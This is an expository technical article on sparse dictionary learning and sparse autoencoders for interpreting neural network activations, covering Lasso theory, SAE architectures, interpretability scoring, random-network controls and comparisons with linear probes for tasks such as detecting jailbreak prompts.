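# Sparse dictionary learning for interpretable features, and how reliable sparse codes are when the dictionary is imperfect

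## Sparse coding, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that learn a set of building blocks from data and describe each data point as a combination of a few of them. It was developed in signal processing, mainly for images and sound. Since about 2023, interpretability researchers have used one version, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the internal states of language and vision models into parts that a person might be able to name. The learned blocks are never exactly right, so it is unclear how far the descriptions built from them can be trusted.

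The data in this case are activation vectors. For each piece of the input, such as a word fragment or an image patch, every layer of a neural network produces an activation vector, which is a list of numbers that the next layer takes in. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, this vector has 512 entries. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

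### A dictionary and a code

A dictionary is a matrix D whose columns, called atoms, are directions in the data space, normally scaled to length 1. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the data have dimensions. A sparse code for an activation vector x is a vector of coefficients z, most of them zero, such that Dz is close to x. The atoms with non-zero coefficients form the code's support.

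A dictionary for the plane might have three atoms: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The point x = (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, so (1.2, 1.6, 0) is a valid code for it. The code (0.6, 0.8, 1) is also valid, as are infinitely many others, because three atoms in two dimensions leave one degree of freedom. Only (0, 0, 2) uses a single atom. If the data really do consist of a few features at a time, this is the code to prefer.

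Real problems are larger. In *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) describe a typical dictionary for image patches of 10 by 10 pixels as having 200 atoms, with perhaps ten used for any one patch. For neural networks, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, formally state the working assumption that each activation is approximately a combination of at most k atoms from a dictionary with far more atoms than dimensions, and that any two atoms are nearly orthogonal.

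### The Lasso and its optimality conditions

Searching for the code with the fewest non-zero entries is NP-hard for general dictionaries. The usual way round this is to charge for the sum of the absolute coefficients, the L1 penalty, in place of their number. The code for x is then the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is |z₁| + |z₂| + …, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on the coefficients. Statisticians call this problem the Lasso. For a fixed D, the Lasso encoder maps x to the minimising z. Many papers on SAEs leave out the ½, so their λ corresponds to λ/2 here.

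A short argument tells us what the minimiser looks like. Let r = x − Dz be the residual, the part of x that the code leaves unexplained, and let the correlation of an atom with the residual mean the inner product dⱼᵀr. Raising zⱼ by a tiny amount t lowers the reconstruction term by about t·dⱼᵀr. If zⱼ is positive, the same move raises the penalty by tλ, and moving down does the reverse. At a minimum neither move can help, so the two must balance exactly. If zⱼ is zero, a move in either direction costs tλ, and it pays only when the correlation exceeds λ in absolute value. Hence:

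- for an active atom, dⱼᵀr = λ·sign(zⱼ), so its absolute correlation is exactly λ;
- for an inactive atom, |dⱼᵀr| ≤ λ.

Because the objective is convex in z, any code that meets these conditions is a solution. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) contains a similar elementary proof.

In the example with λ = 0.5, the Lasso code is (0, 0, 1.5). Its residual is (0.3, 0.4), and the correlations of the three atoms with it are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The active atom's correlation equals λ, and the other two are below it. The encoder margin is the gap between λ and the closest correlation of an unused atom, here 0.1. The best code that uses only d₁ and d₂ is (0.7, 1.1, 0). It leaves a residual of (0.5, 0.5), whose correlation with d₃ is 0.7. This exceeds λ and so violates the condition, and the objective is 1.15, compared with 0.875 for the Lasso code.

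With an overcomplete dictionary the solution need not be unique. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, ran two algorithms on one problem with ten atoms in five dimensions. One returned a code with four active atoms, the other a code with three of those four. Anyone reading the support as a list of features would have drawn a different conclusion from each. There are limits to the disagreement: all solutions of a given problem have the same reconstruction Dz and the same L1 norm, and no two of them give an atom opposite signs. Exact ties are also exceptional. If the entries of D come from a continuous probability distribution, the code is unique with probability one. On its support S, with signs s, it then has the closed form

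z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀx − λs)

where D_S holds only the active atoms. Uniqueness for one exact D is still compatible with a large change in z when D changes slightly.

### Soft thresholding and shrinkage

The Lasso has a simple solution when the atoms are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are at right angles, with as many atoms as dimensions. Put β = Dᵀx, the list of correlations between the atoms and the input. Multiplying by Dᵀ then preserves lengths, so ‖x − Dz‖² = ‖β − z‖², and the objective falls apart into one small problem per atom:

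½(βⱼ − zⱼ)² + λ|zⱼ|

Suppose βⱼ is positive. For positive zⱼ the derivative is zⱼ − βⱼ + λ, which vanishes at zⱼ = βⱼ − λ. If βⱼ is no larger than λ, that point is not positive and the minimum sits at zero. Negative βⱼ gives the mirror image. In one formula,

zⱼ = sign(βⱼ)·max(|βⱼ| − λ, 0)

This operation is soft thresholding, and it sets small coefficients to exactly zero. If we replace λ|zⱼ| with the squared penalty (λ/2)zⱼ², the solution is instead βⱼ/(1 + λ), which is non-zero whenever βⱼ is non-zero.

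Soft thresholding sets small coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the remaining ones by λ. With λ = 0.5, correlations of 3, 1.2 and 0.3 become coefficients of 2.5, 0.7 and 0, so the strongest feature loses a sixth of its strength and the weaker surviving one loses more than 40%. Hard thresholding avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k largest values of β unchanged and setting the rest to zero. It gives the best k-atom code when the dictionary is orthonormal.

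When atoms are correlated, the closed form above gives the code as the ordinary least-squares fit on the support minus λ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s. For two active atoms with cosine c, each coefficient shrinks by λ/(1 + c) if their signs match and by λ/(1 − c) if they differ, which is 5λ at c = 0.8. A Lasso-type encoder therefore underestimates how strongly features are present, and the bias varies with how similar the active atoms are.

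### Learning the dictionary

So far we have assumed that the dictionary D is given. Dictionary learning instead learns D from a collection of inputs x₁, x₂, … by minimising the sum of their Lasso objectives over both the codes and D. The atoms need a limit on their length, usually 1. Without it, one could keep doubling every atom and halving every coefficient, which would halve the penalty each time without changing the reconstruction.

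Most algorithms alternate between computing a code for each input with D fixed and improving the atoms with the codes fixed. Both steps are convex problems, and the second is a constrained least-squares problem. The online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues processes one input at a time and keeps running totals of past codes so that it never has to revisit old data. It updates an atom by adding the average of the current residuals, weighting each input by how much its code uses that atom, and then rescales the atom if it is longer than 1.

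The joint problem is not convex, since D and z enter as a product. For example, let x = 1, with a single atom d and coefficient z. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both reconstruct x perfectly, and the objective equals λ at each. At their midpoint, (0, 0), the reconstruction is zero and the objective equals ½. If the objective were convex, its value at the midpoint could not exceed λ, but it does whenever λ is below ½. Every dictionary has the same symmetry. Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach (2012) point out in *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* that flipping the sign of an atom or reordering the atoms leaves the objective unchanged. A dictionary of three atoms therefore has 48 equivalent versions, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching the order and signs of their atoms first.

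Differences in the sign or order of dictionary atoms are harmless. But because the objective is non-convex, an alternating method can also settle at inequivalent dictionaries depending on where it starts. Mairal and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point of the objective, which need not be the best dictionary.

### Measures of overlap between atoms

How well a code pins down its features depends heavily on how much the atoms resemble one another. The simplest measure is mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms:

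μ(D) = max over i ≠ j of |dᵢᵀdⱼ|

It is 0 for an orthogonal dictionary and 1 if two atoms lie on the same line. In the three-atom example it is 0.8, which is the value for the pair d₂ and d₃.

Coherence only compares pairs, and a group of atoms can be nearly redundant even though no two of them are close. Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, use a quantity that covers groups, the s-incoherence:

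μ_s(D) = min over all sets Λ of s atoms of σ_min(D_Λ)²

Here σ_min is the smallest (s-th) singular value of the matrix made of those s atoms. Equivalently, μ_s is the smallest value of ‖Dz‖² when z has length 1 and uses at most s atoms. When μ_s is near zero, some combination of s atoms almost cancels, so very different codes can give almost the same input. A large s-incoherence is therefore good, whereas a large coherence μ is bad. For unit-length atoms, μ₂ = 1 − μ, which is 0.2 in the example. The three atoms in the example are linearly dependent, so μ₃ = 0.

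The restricted isometry property (RIP) bounds the distortion from both sides. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, state it for a dictionary of order s with constant δ_s as

(1 − δ_s)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖z‖² for every z with at most s non-zero entries

so that D neither stretches nor squashes sparse codes by much. It follows that μ_s is at least 1 − δ_s. The property matters because of what it rules out. If two different codes with k atoms each gave the same input, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and D would send it to zero, which is impossible when δ₂ₖ is below 1. In the example this holds for k = 1: no input has two different one-atom codes. It fails for k = 2, where the point (1, 2) is both d₁ + 2d₂ and 2.5d₃ − 0.5d₁.

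These conditions can be hard to check on a real dictionary. With 16,384 atoms, a computer can check all of the roughly 134 million pairs, but not the more than 10³⁵ sets of ten. The bound μ_s ≥ 1 − (s − 1)μ requires only the pairwise comparisons, and it helps when atoms are almost orthogonal. For example, a coherence of 0.05 guarantees μ₁₀ ≥ 0.55. The bound is uninformative when the coherence is large, and Mairal and colleagues observed that the columns of learned dictionaries are in general highly correlated. Their observation comes from images and other classical data, but it fits poorly with the assumption of nearly orthogonal atoms that Mencattini and colleagues report for neural networks.

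### Sparse autoencoders

Solving a Lasso for every activation vector is expensive when there are billions of them. An SAE trains a small network to produce the code in one pass, and learns the dictionary at the same time. The usual term is amortised inference: the cost of optimisation falls on training, and each new code is then cheap. The baseline design in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is

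z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The matrix W_enc turns the input into one score per atom, and b_enc shifts the scores. The ReLU activation replaces negative scores with zero, so coefficients are never negative. The decoder W_dec is the dictionary, with one atom per column. The vector b_pre is a learned centre, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training adjusts all of these by gradient descent to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over the whole data set. As in the Lasso, the L1 penalty encourages sparse codes but also shrinks the coefficients. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), this makes the SAE's activation strengths systematically too low.

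TopK is the main alternative to ReLU with L1. It keeps the k largest scores, sets the others to zero, and drops the L1 penalty from the loss. The rule comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Gao and colleagues adopted it because it removes the shrinkage caused by L1 and lets the user set the number of active atoms directly instead of tuning λ by trial and error. They also found that it gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and they trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4. But an atom whose score never makes the top k receives no gradient and stops changing. Such "dead" atoms also occur in other large SAEs. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of atoms die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest model by initializing the encoder carefully and adding a loss term that trains dead atoms to model the reconstruction error.

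We can see how a one-pass code differs from a Lasso code by returning to x = (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly 2d₃. The simplest encoder uses the atoms as the rows of W_enc, which gives scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0.

| Method | Code z | Reconstruction Dz |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, λ = 0.5 | (0, 0, 1.5) | (0.9, 1.2) |
| One pass, ReLU with offset −0.5 | (0.7, 1.1, 1.5) | (1.6, 2.3) |
| One pass, TopK with k = 1 | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
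| One pass, TopK with k = 2 | (0, 1.6, 2) | (1.2, 3.2) |

The ReLU encoder activates three features when only one is present. It scores each atom against the whole input, so d₁ and d₂ activate because they overlap with d₃. The Lasso scores atoms against the residual left after subtracting d₃'s contribution. TopK gives the correct code at k = 1, but at k = 2 it counts part of the input twice. Iterative solvers such as ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) and its faster variant FISTA start with nearly the same calculation as the ReLU encoder. They then reconstruct x, measure the error, and correct the coefficients, repeating until the code stops changing.

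Training can choose better encoder weights than these, since nothing forces the rows of W_enc to equal the atoms, but it cannot fully repair the ReLU encoder. Suppose the coefficient of d₃ must stay at zero for every positive multiple of d₁ and of d₂. Then the offset for d₃ cannot be positive, and neither can the inner product of its encoder row with d₁ or d₂. Since d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, the row's inner product with d₃ cannot be positive either, so the atom never activates, even when the input is a positive multiple of d₃. The Lasso encoder gets the support right for single-atom inputs from this dictionary as soon as their strength exceeds λ. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves more generally that an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity cannot achieve exact recovery for inputs that combine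 up to K ≥ 2 features, even in settings where exact recovery is possible in principle.

### Errors in the dictionary, the code and the label

Suppose someone reports that a text activates the atom for legal language at strength 3. That claim depends on the dictionary, the code computed from it, and the name that a person or another model gave the atom, and any one of these can be wrong even when the other two are right.

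Suppose training never found d₃. The Lasso on the remaining two atoms then gives 2d₃ the code (0.7, 1.1). This code meets the optimality conditions exactly, so the coding step is correct, but it represents one feature as two. Some dictionary errors cannot be corrected by any reconstruction loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction cannot separate them without further assumptions.

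The ReLU row in the table shows the opposite case, where the atoms are exact but the code is wrong. Researchers can test whether errors come from the dictionary or the encoder by keeping an SAE's dictionary, discarding its encoder and solving for each code from scratch. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this on synthetic data, the codes hardly improved. The same solver recovered the codes almost perfectly with the true dictionary, so the dictionary was the larger problem in their experiments.

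Dictionary learning produces atoms without labels. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), people interpret an atom by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or by intervening on the model along its direction and watching the effect. A label can fit the strongest examples and still be too broad. For example, Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automated scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every instance of "stop". They add that this kind of failure gets worse as SAEs grow, because the features become rarer and more specific.

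## Why sparse coding was proposed for finding interpretable features

Interpretability researchers turned to sparse coding because single neurons were hard to interpret. The natural way to study a neuron is to look for a common theme among the inputs that activate it most, but often there is none. In the best-known case, a neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Early attempts to label neurons in bulk had little success. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that in 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

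### The superposition argument

Superposition offers an explanation. Suppose a network needs to keep track of far more features than it has dimensions. It can give each feature i its own direction dᵢ, as long as the directions are nearly at right angles, and represent an input as x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. A later layer that wants to know the strength of feature j can take the inner product of x with dⱼ, which gives

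dⱼᵀx = zⱼ + Σ zᵢ dᵢᵀdⱼ, summing over all i ≠ j

Interference from other features depends mostly on how many are active at once. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, so k other active features of strength 1 produce interference of about √(k/n). In 512 dimensions, ten active features produce interference of about 0.14, compared with a signal of 1. If 256 are active, the interference is about 0.71 and the signal is hard to make out. The total number of stored features does not appear in this estimate, although with very many of them, a few will have unusually large interference.

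Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. They trained networks to compress artificial features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were active most of the time, the networks represented the most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than the layer had dimensions, such as five features in a plane, arranged as a pentagon.

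If language models work in a similar way, we should expect polysemantic neurons. Each neuron corresponds to a coordinate axis, and when thousands of feature directions share a few hundred axes, each axis has a component along many unrelated features. The remedy is to look for the feature directions instead of studying the axes. Because each input contains only a few of the many features, finding these directions is a sparse dictionary learning problem.

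The argument depends on features being directions that add linearly, on each feature being rarely active, and on people being able to understand the directions once they are found. The third assumption does not follow from the other two, because a sparse description could be accurate and still be meaningless to a human reader.

### Why reconstruction alone cannot find the directions

An ordinary autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct its input, with no cost on the code. It cannot identify features, because many different dictionaries reconstruct equally well. Let Q be any rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Then

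(DQ)(Qᵀz) = Dz

For a rotation Q, the dictionary DQ has entirely different atoms from D but gives the same reconstructions if the codes are rotated to match. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks one dictionary by choosing orthogonal directions of greatest variance. But variance may have little to do with features. If two independent features have equal variance, every rotation of them has the same variance, so PCA can't identify the original two.

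A sparsity penalty can distinguish the true feature directions from rotated ones that reconstruct the inputs equally well. Take two features that lie along the axes of a plane, never occur together, and have strength 1 when active. The inputs are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the true directions as atoms, each code has an L1 norm of 1. If we rotate the atoms by 45 degrees, each input needs two coefficients of size 0.71, and the L1 norm rises to 1.41. For a rotation by θ, the L1 norm is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which equals 1 only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation only reorders the atoms or flips their signs. A squared penalty would not help, because rotation preserves the sum of squares.

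Whether minimizing the L1 norm recovers two features depends on how often they occur together. Suppose a fraction q of the inputs contain both features at strength 1, and the rest contain only one, also at strength 1. The average L1 norm with the true atoms is then 1 + q. With atoms at 45 degrees to the true ones, it is √2 for every input, including those with both features, because (1, 1) now lies along one atom. No intermediate angle gives a lower average than the better of these two. The true atoms therefore give the lowest average only when q is below √2 − 1, or about 41%. Above that, the dictionary with the lowest average has one atom for the two features together and another for the difference between them. A sparsity penalty therefore recovers the features only if they are sparse, which is an assumption in real networks.

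### Why the absolute value

The most direct sparsity penalty is the number of non-zero coefficients, but this is hard to minimize. It requires a search over all supports, and its gradient is no help because the count stays constant under small changes to a non-zero coefficient and jumps when the coefficient reaches zero. The L1 norm is the closest convex substitute because, for coefficients between −1 and 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count. It has a useful slope everywhere except at zero, where its kink produces exact zeros.

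There is also a statistical justification. Suppose that x equals Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and that before seeing x we believe each coefficient to be independent with a Laplace density, proportional to exp(−|zⱼ|/b). This density has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The negative logarithm of the probability of z given x is, up to a constant,

‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²) + ‖z‖₁/b

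Multiplying by σ² gives the Lasso objective with λ = σ²/b, so the Lasso code is the most probable code under this model. For example, a noise variance of 0.1 and b = 0.2 give λ = 0.5. A Gaussian prior would give the squared penalty instead, which doesn't change when the code is rotated.

The L1 penalty is popular mainly because it is easy to compute. The Laplace prior it corresponds to is not a very convincing description of features in a network. A coefficient drawn from this prior is never exactly zero, and about 90% of draws are larger in size than b/10. A better model would make most coefficients exactly zero and draw the rest from some broad distribution, but fitting it would again require counting non-zeros and doing the hard search. The prior also treats features as independent, although "court" and "judge" tend to appear in the same texts.

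### From image patches to language models

Sparse coding is older than deep learning. In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions and angles. They learned 192 basis functions from 16 by 16 pixel patches of natural scenes by minimising squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity cost, trying three costs including the absolute value. The learned functions were small, oriented edge detectors, much like the responses physiologists had recorded from real cells, whereas PCA on image patches gives patterns that spread across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field could check their result against those recordings, but no such check is available for language models.

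Sparse coding was next applied to word vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that represent a word's meaning. Their individual entries are as hard to interpret as neurons. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) used an L1 penalty to convert them into longer, sparse vectors. To test interpretability, people were shown several words that scored highly on one dimension and one that did not, and they picked out the odd word more often with the sparse vectors. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2018) argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. It recovered the senses using sparse coding with about 2,000 atoms, at most five per word. This weighted sum is close to the later idea of superposition, with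 word senses in place of features.

Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun (2021) applied sparse coding to the internal states of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, rather than to fixed word vectors. They fitted one dictionary to several layers at once, then read the passages that activated each atom most strongly. They found that atoms could have recognisable meanings, but inspecting them by hand does not scale to large dictionaries, and fitting each code by optimisation is slow.

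Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) proposed SAEs as an alternative that needs less computation in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, and tested them on artificial data with known features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later repeated the test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active in each sample. They found a range of L1 penalties in which an SAE with enough atoms recovered the true features almost perfectly. SAEs can therefore undo superposition when the data have the assumed structure. In 2023 two groups tried SAEs on language models.

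### How the 2023 papers measured interpretability

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on small models from the Pythia family. They scored the atoms with an automated method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. GPT-4 reads text passages and an atom's activation on each token (word fragment), then writes a short explanation. A language model then uses only the explanation to predict the activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

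On average, the SAE atoms scored higher than the baselines, which were single neurons, random directions, PCA, and independent component analysis (a classical method for finding statistically independent directions). Their absolute scores were modest, however. Among the first five atoms of one layer, an atom for the number 5 scored 0.57, one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for parts of names scored 0.33, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. The fifth, explained as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

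At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) also used human judgement. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, they trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. One author rated 412 samples without knowing whether each came from an atom or a neuron. Each sample covered a range of activation strengths. The rubric ran from 0 to 14 and covered, among other things, the rater's confidence in an explanation and how consistently the examples fitted it. The median was 12 for SAE atoms and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater could not form any hypothesis. The atoms also did better in automated scoring.

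This large difference in a blind comparison explains much of the enthusiasm that followed. But the model was tiny, there was one rater, and the comparison tested only whether a description matched the text that activated an atom. A description can match even if the atom plays no part in how the model reaches its answers.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that average scores can also mislead because researchers usually sample atoms uniformly. An atom that is active on a tenth of all tokens then counts the same as one that is active on one token in a million. A dictionary can therefore have a high average score even if its most frequently active atoms, which users will see most often, make no sense. The team experimented with weighting each score by how often the atom is active.

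### Replacing L1

Both 2023 papers used ReLU encoders with an L1 penalty, which researchers soon tried to improve on. L1 both selects the active atoms and shrinks their coefficients, and later designs separate the two effects.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced gated SAEs, in which one part of the encoder decides whether an atom is active and another estimates its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the part that makes the decision. They reported that gated SAEs needed about half as many active atoms as earlier SAEs for a comparable reconstruction, and that people found the atoms about as interpretable. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) described JumpReLU, which gives each atom a learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it stay the same. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 3, 1.2 and 0.3 become 3, 1.2 and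 0, without the shrinkage of soft thresholding. Training penalizes the number of active atoms directly. Since that number has no useful gradient, the method uses a smoothed estimate of the gradient near the threshold. TopK uses no sparsity penalty.

Counting atoms has another advantage over L1. In the example of the two features in a plane, suppose the features sometimes occur together, with varying relative strengths. Atoms rotated by 45 degrees then need two coefficients for nearly every input, while the true atoms need only one whenever a feature occurs alone. The true atoms therefore use fewer coefficients on average, even if most inputs contain both features. L1 can still favour the rotated atoms because it adds up the sizes of the coefficients, regardless of how many there are.

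Dropping L1 made the coding problem non-convex. This made little practical difference because SAE training was already non-convex. It matters more for theory, because results about the Lasso solution do not automatically apply to a gated, JumpReLU or TopK encoder.

Researchers mostly judged new sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says this measure may be a poor guide to usefulness. In 2025, Heap and colleagues tested whether standard scores could distinguish a trained network from a random one, and other groups tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task.

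### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A network with random weights has not learned anything. If SAEs trained on it score as well as SAEs trained on a real model, the score cannot be measuring learned features. Heap and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model:

- models with every weight redrawn from a Gaussian matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights;
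- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input;
- the models as they stood before the first training step.

As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of token embeddings, so that the same word had a different vector each time. For each case they trained TopK SAEs with 64 times as many atoms as dimensions and 32 active atoms per token. They sampled 100 atoms from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to generate explanations of them. To score each explanation, they had the Llama model classify whether the highlighted tokens in a passage matched the atom's real activity. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

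On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. The result held with ten times more training data in a subset of the experiments, and with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels on a smaller model.

The sparse structure of text itself may be part of the explanation. If an input has the form Dz plus noise, with z sparse, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives (WD)z plus transformed noise, so the atoms change but the code z stays the same. A random layer can therefore pass on sparse structure already in the text, the simplest example being the identity of each word. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

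However, Heap and colleagues found that the atoms in random and trained models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In random models, atoms at every depth tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, such as "Fest" or "trainers". In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some atoms responded to many different tokens while still matching their explanation. Average scores don't show this difference because single-token atoms are very easy to explain.

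Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture something in trained models that is absent from random ones, and other work supports this. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random models at the smallest Pythia sizes. On chess games, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. The comparison with random models weakens the case for treating a high average interpretability score as proof of learned features, but judging individual atoms requires other evidence.

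The problem extends beyond SAEs. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare it to a neuroscience study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The study found apparently meaningful brain activity because the standard analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. Meloux and colleagues argue that an interpretability finding needs to outperform explicit alternative explanations and come with an estimate of its uncertainty.

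### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is about basketball, from a model's activations. The standard kind, a linear probe, learns one weight for each entry of the activation vector. If SAE atoms correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to fit accidental patterns and should do well when training data are scarce or noisy.

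In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 atoms whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, applied to the raw activations. For each task, they chose the baseline with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. This imitates a practitioner who can also use SAEs but must choose a method before seeing the test results.

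With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes performed best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs had no advantage on average under any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, ordinary logistic regression usually generalised better.

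One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". Automated explanations linked one of the eight most informative atoms for this task to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant atom raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024. Some of the weakness therefore came from atoms that happened to correlate with the labels in training, a problem that interpretable atoms were supposed to prevent.

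Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of its key words.

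Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE atom could not fit the training data. With about 20 atoms, the probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new ones. The SAEs' original training data contained no chatbot responses, so Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed about half of the gap.

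Smith and colleagues consider it possible that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and that the linear probe picks up a mixture of many concepts, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. But they also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which combine all the active atoms, and these did significantly worse on new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations. The reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information, so choosing too few atoms cannot be the whole explanation.

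L1 shrinkage does not explain these results, at least in the main experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues, which used JumpReLU SAEs. However, the task favours probes, because a probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect. An SAE learns without labels and might be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Some evidence supports this. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find dataset problems, but then matched the findings with simpler methods.

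Some results do favour SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when labelled data were scarce, removing SAE atoms worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions. Smith and colleagues regard such cases as somewhat niche. They write that no single failure would have persuaded them to change course, but that they expected a major advance in interpretability to have produced more clear successes by then. They decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority but to keep using SAEs to explore unexplained model behaviour.

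### Interpretability practice in late 2026

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards problems where progress can be measured. A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved and detecting problems that do not show up in its written reasoning.

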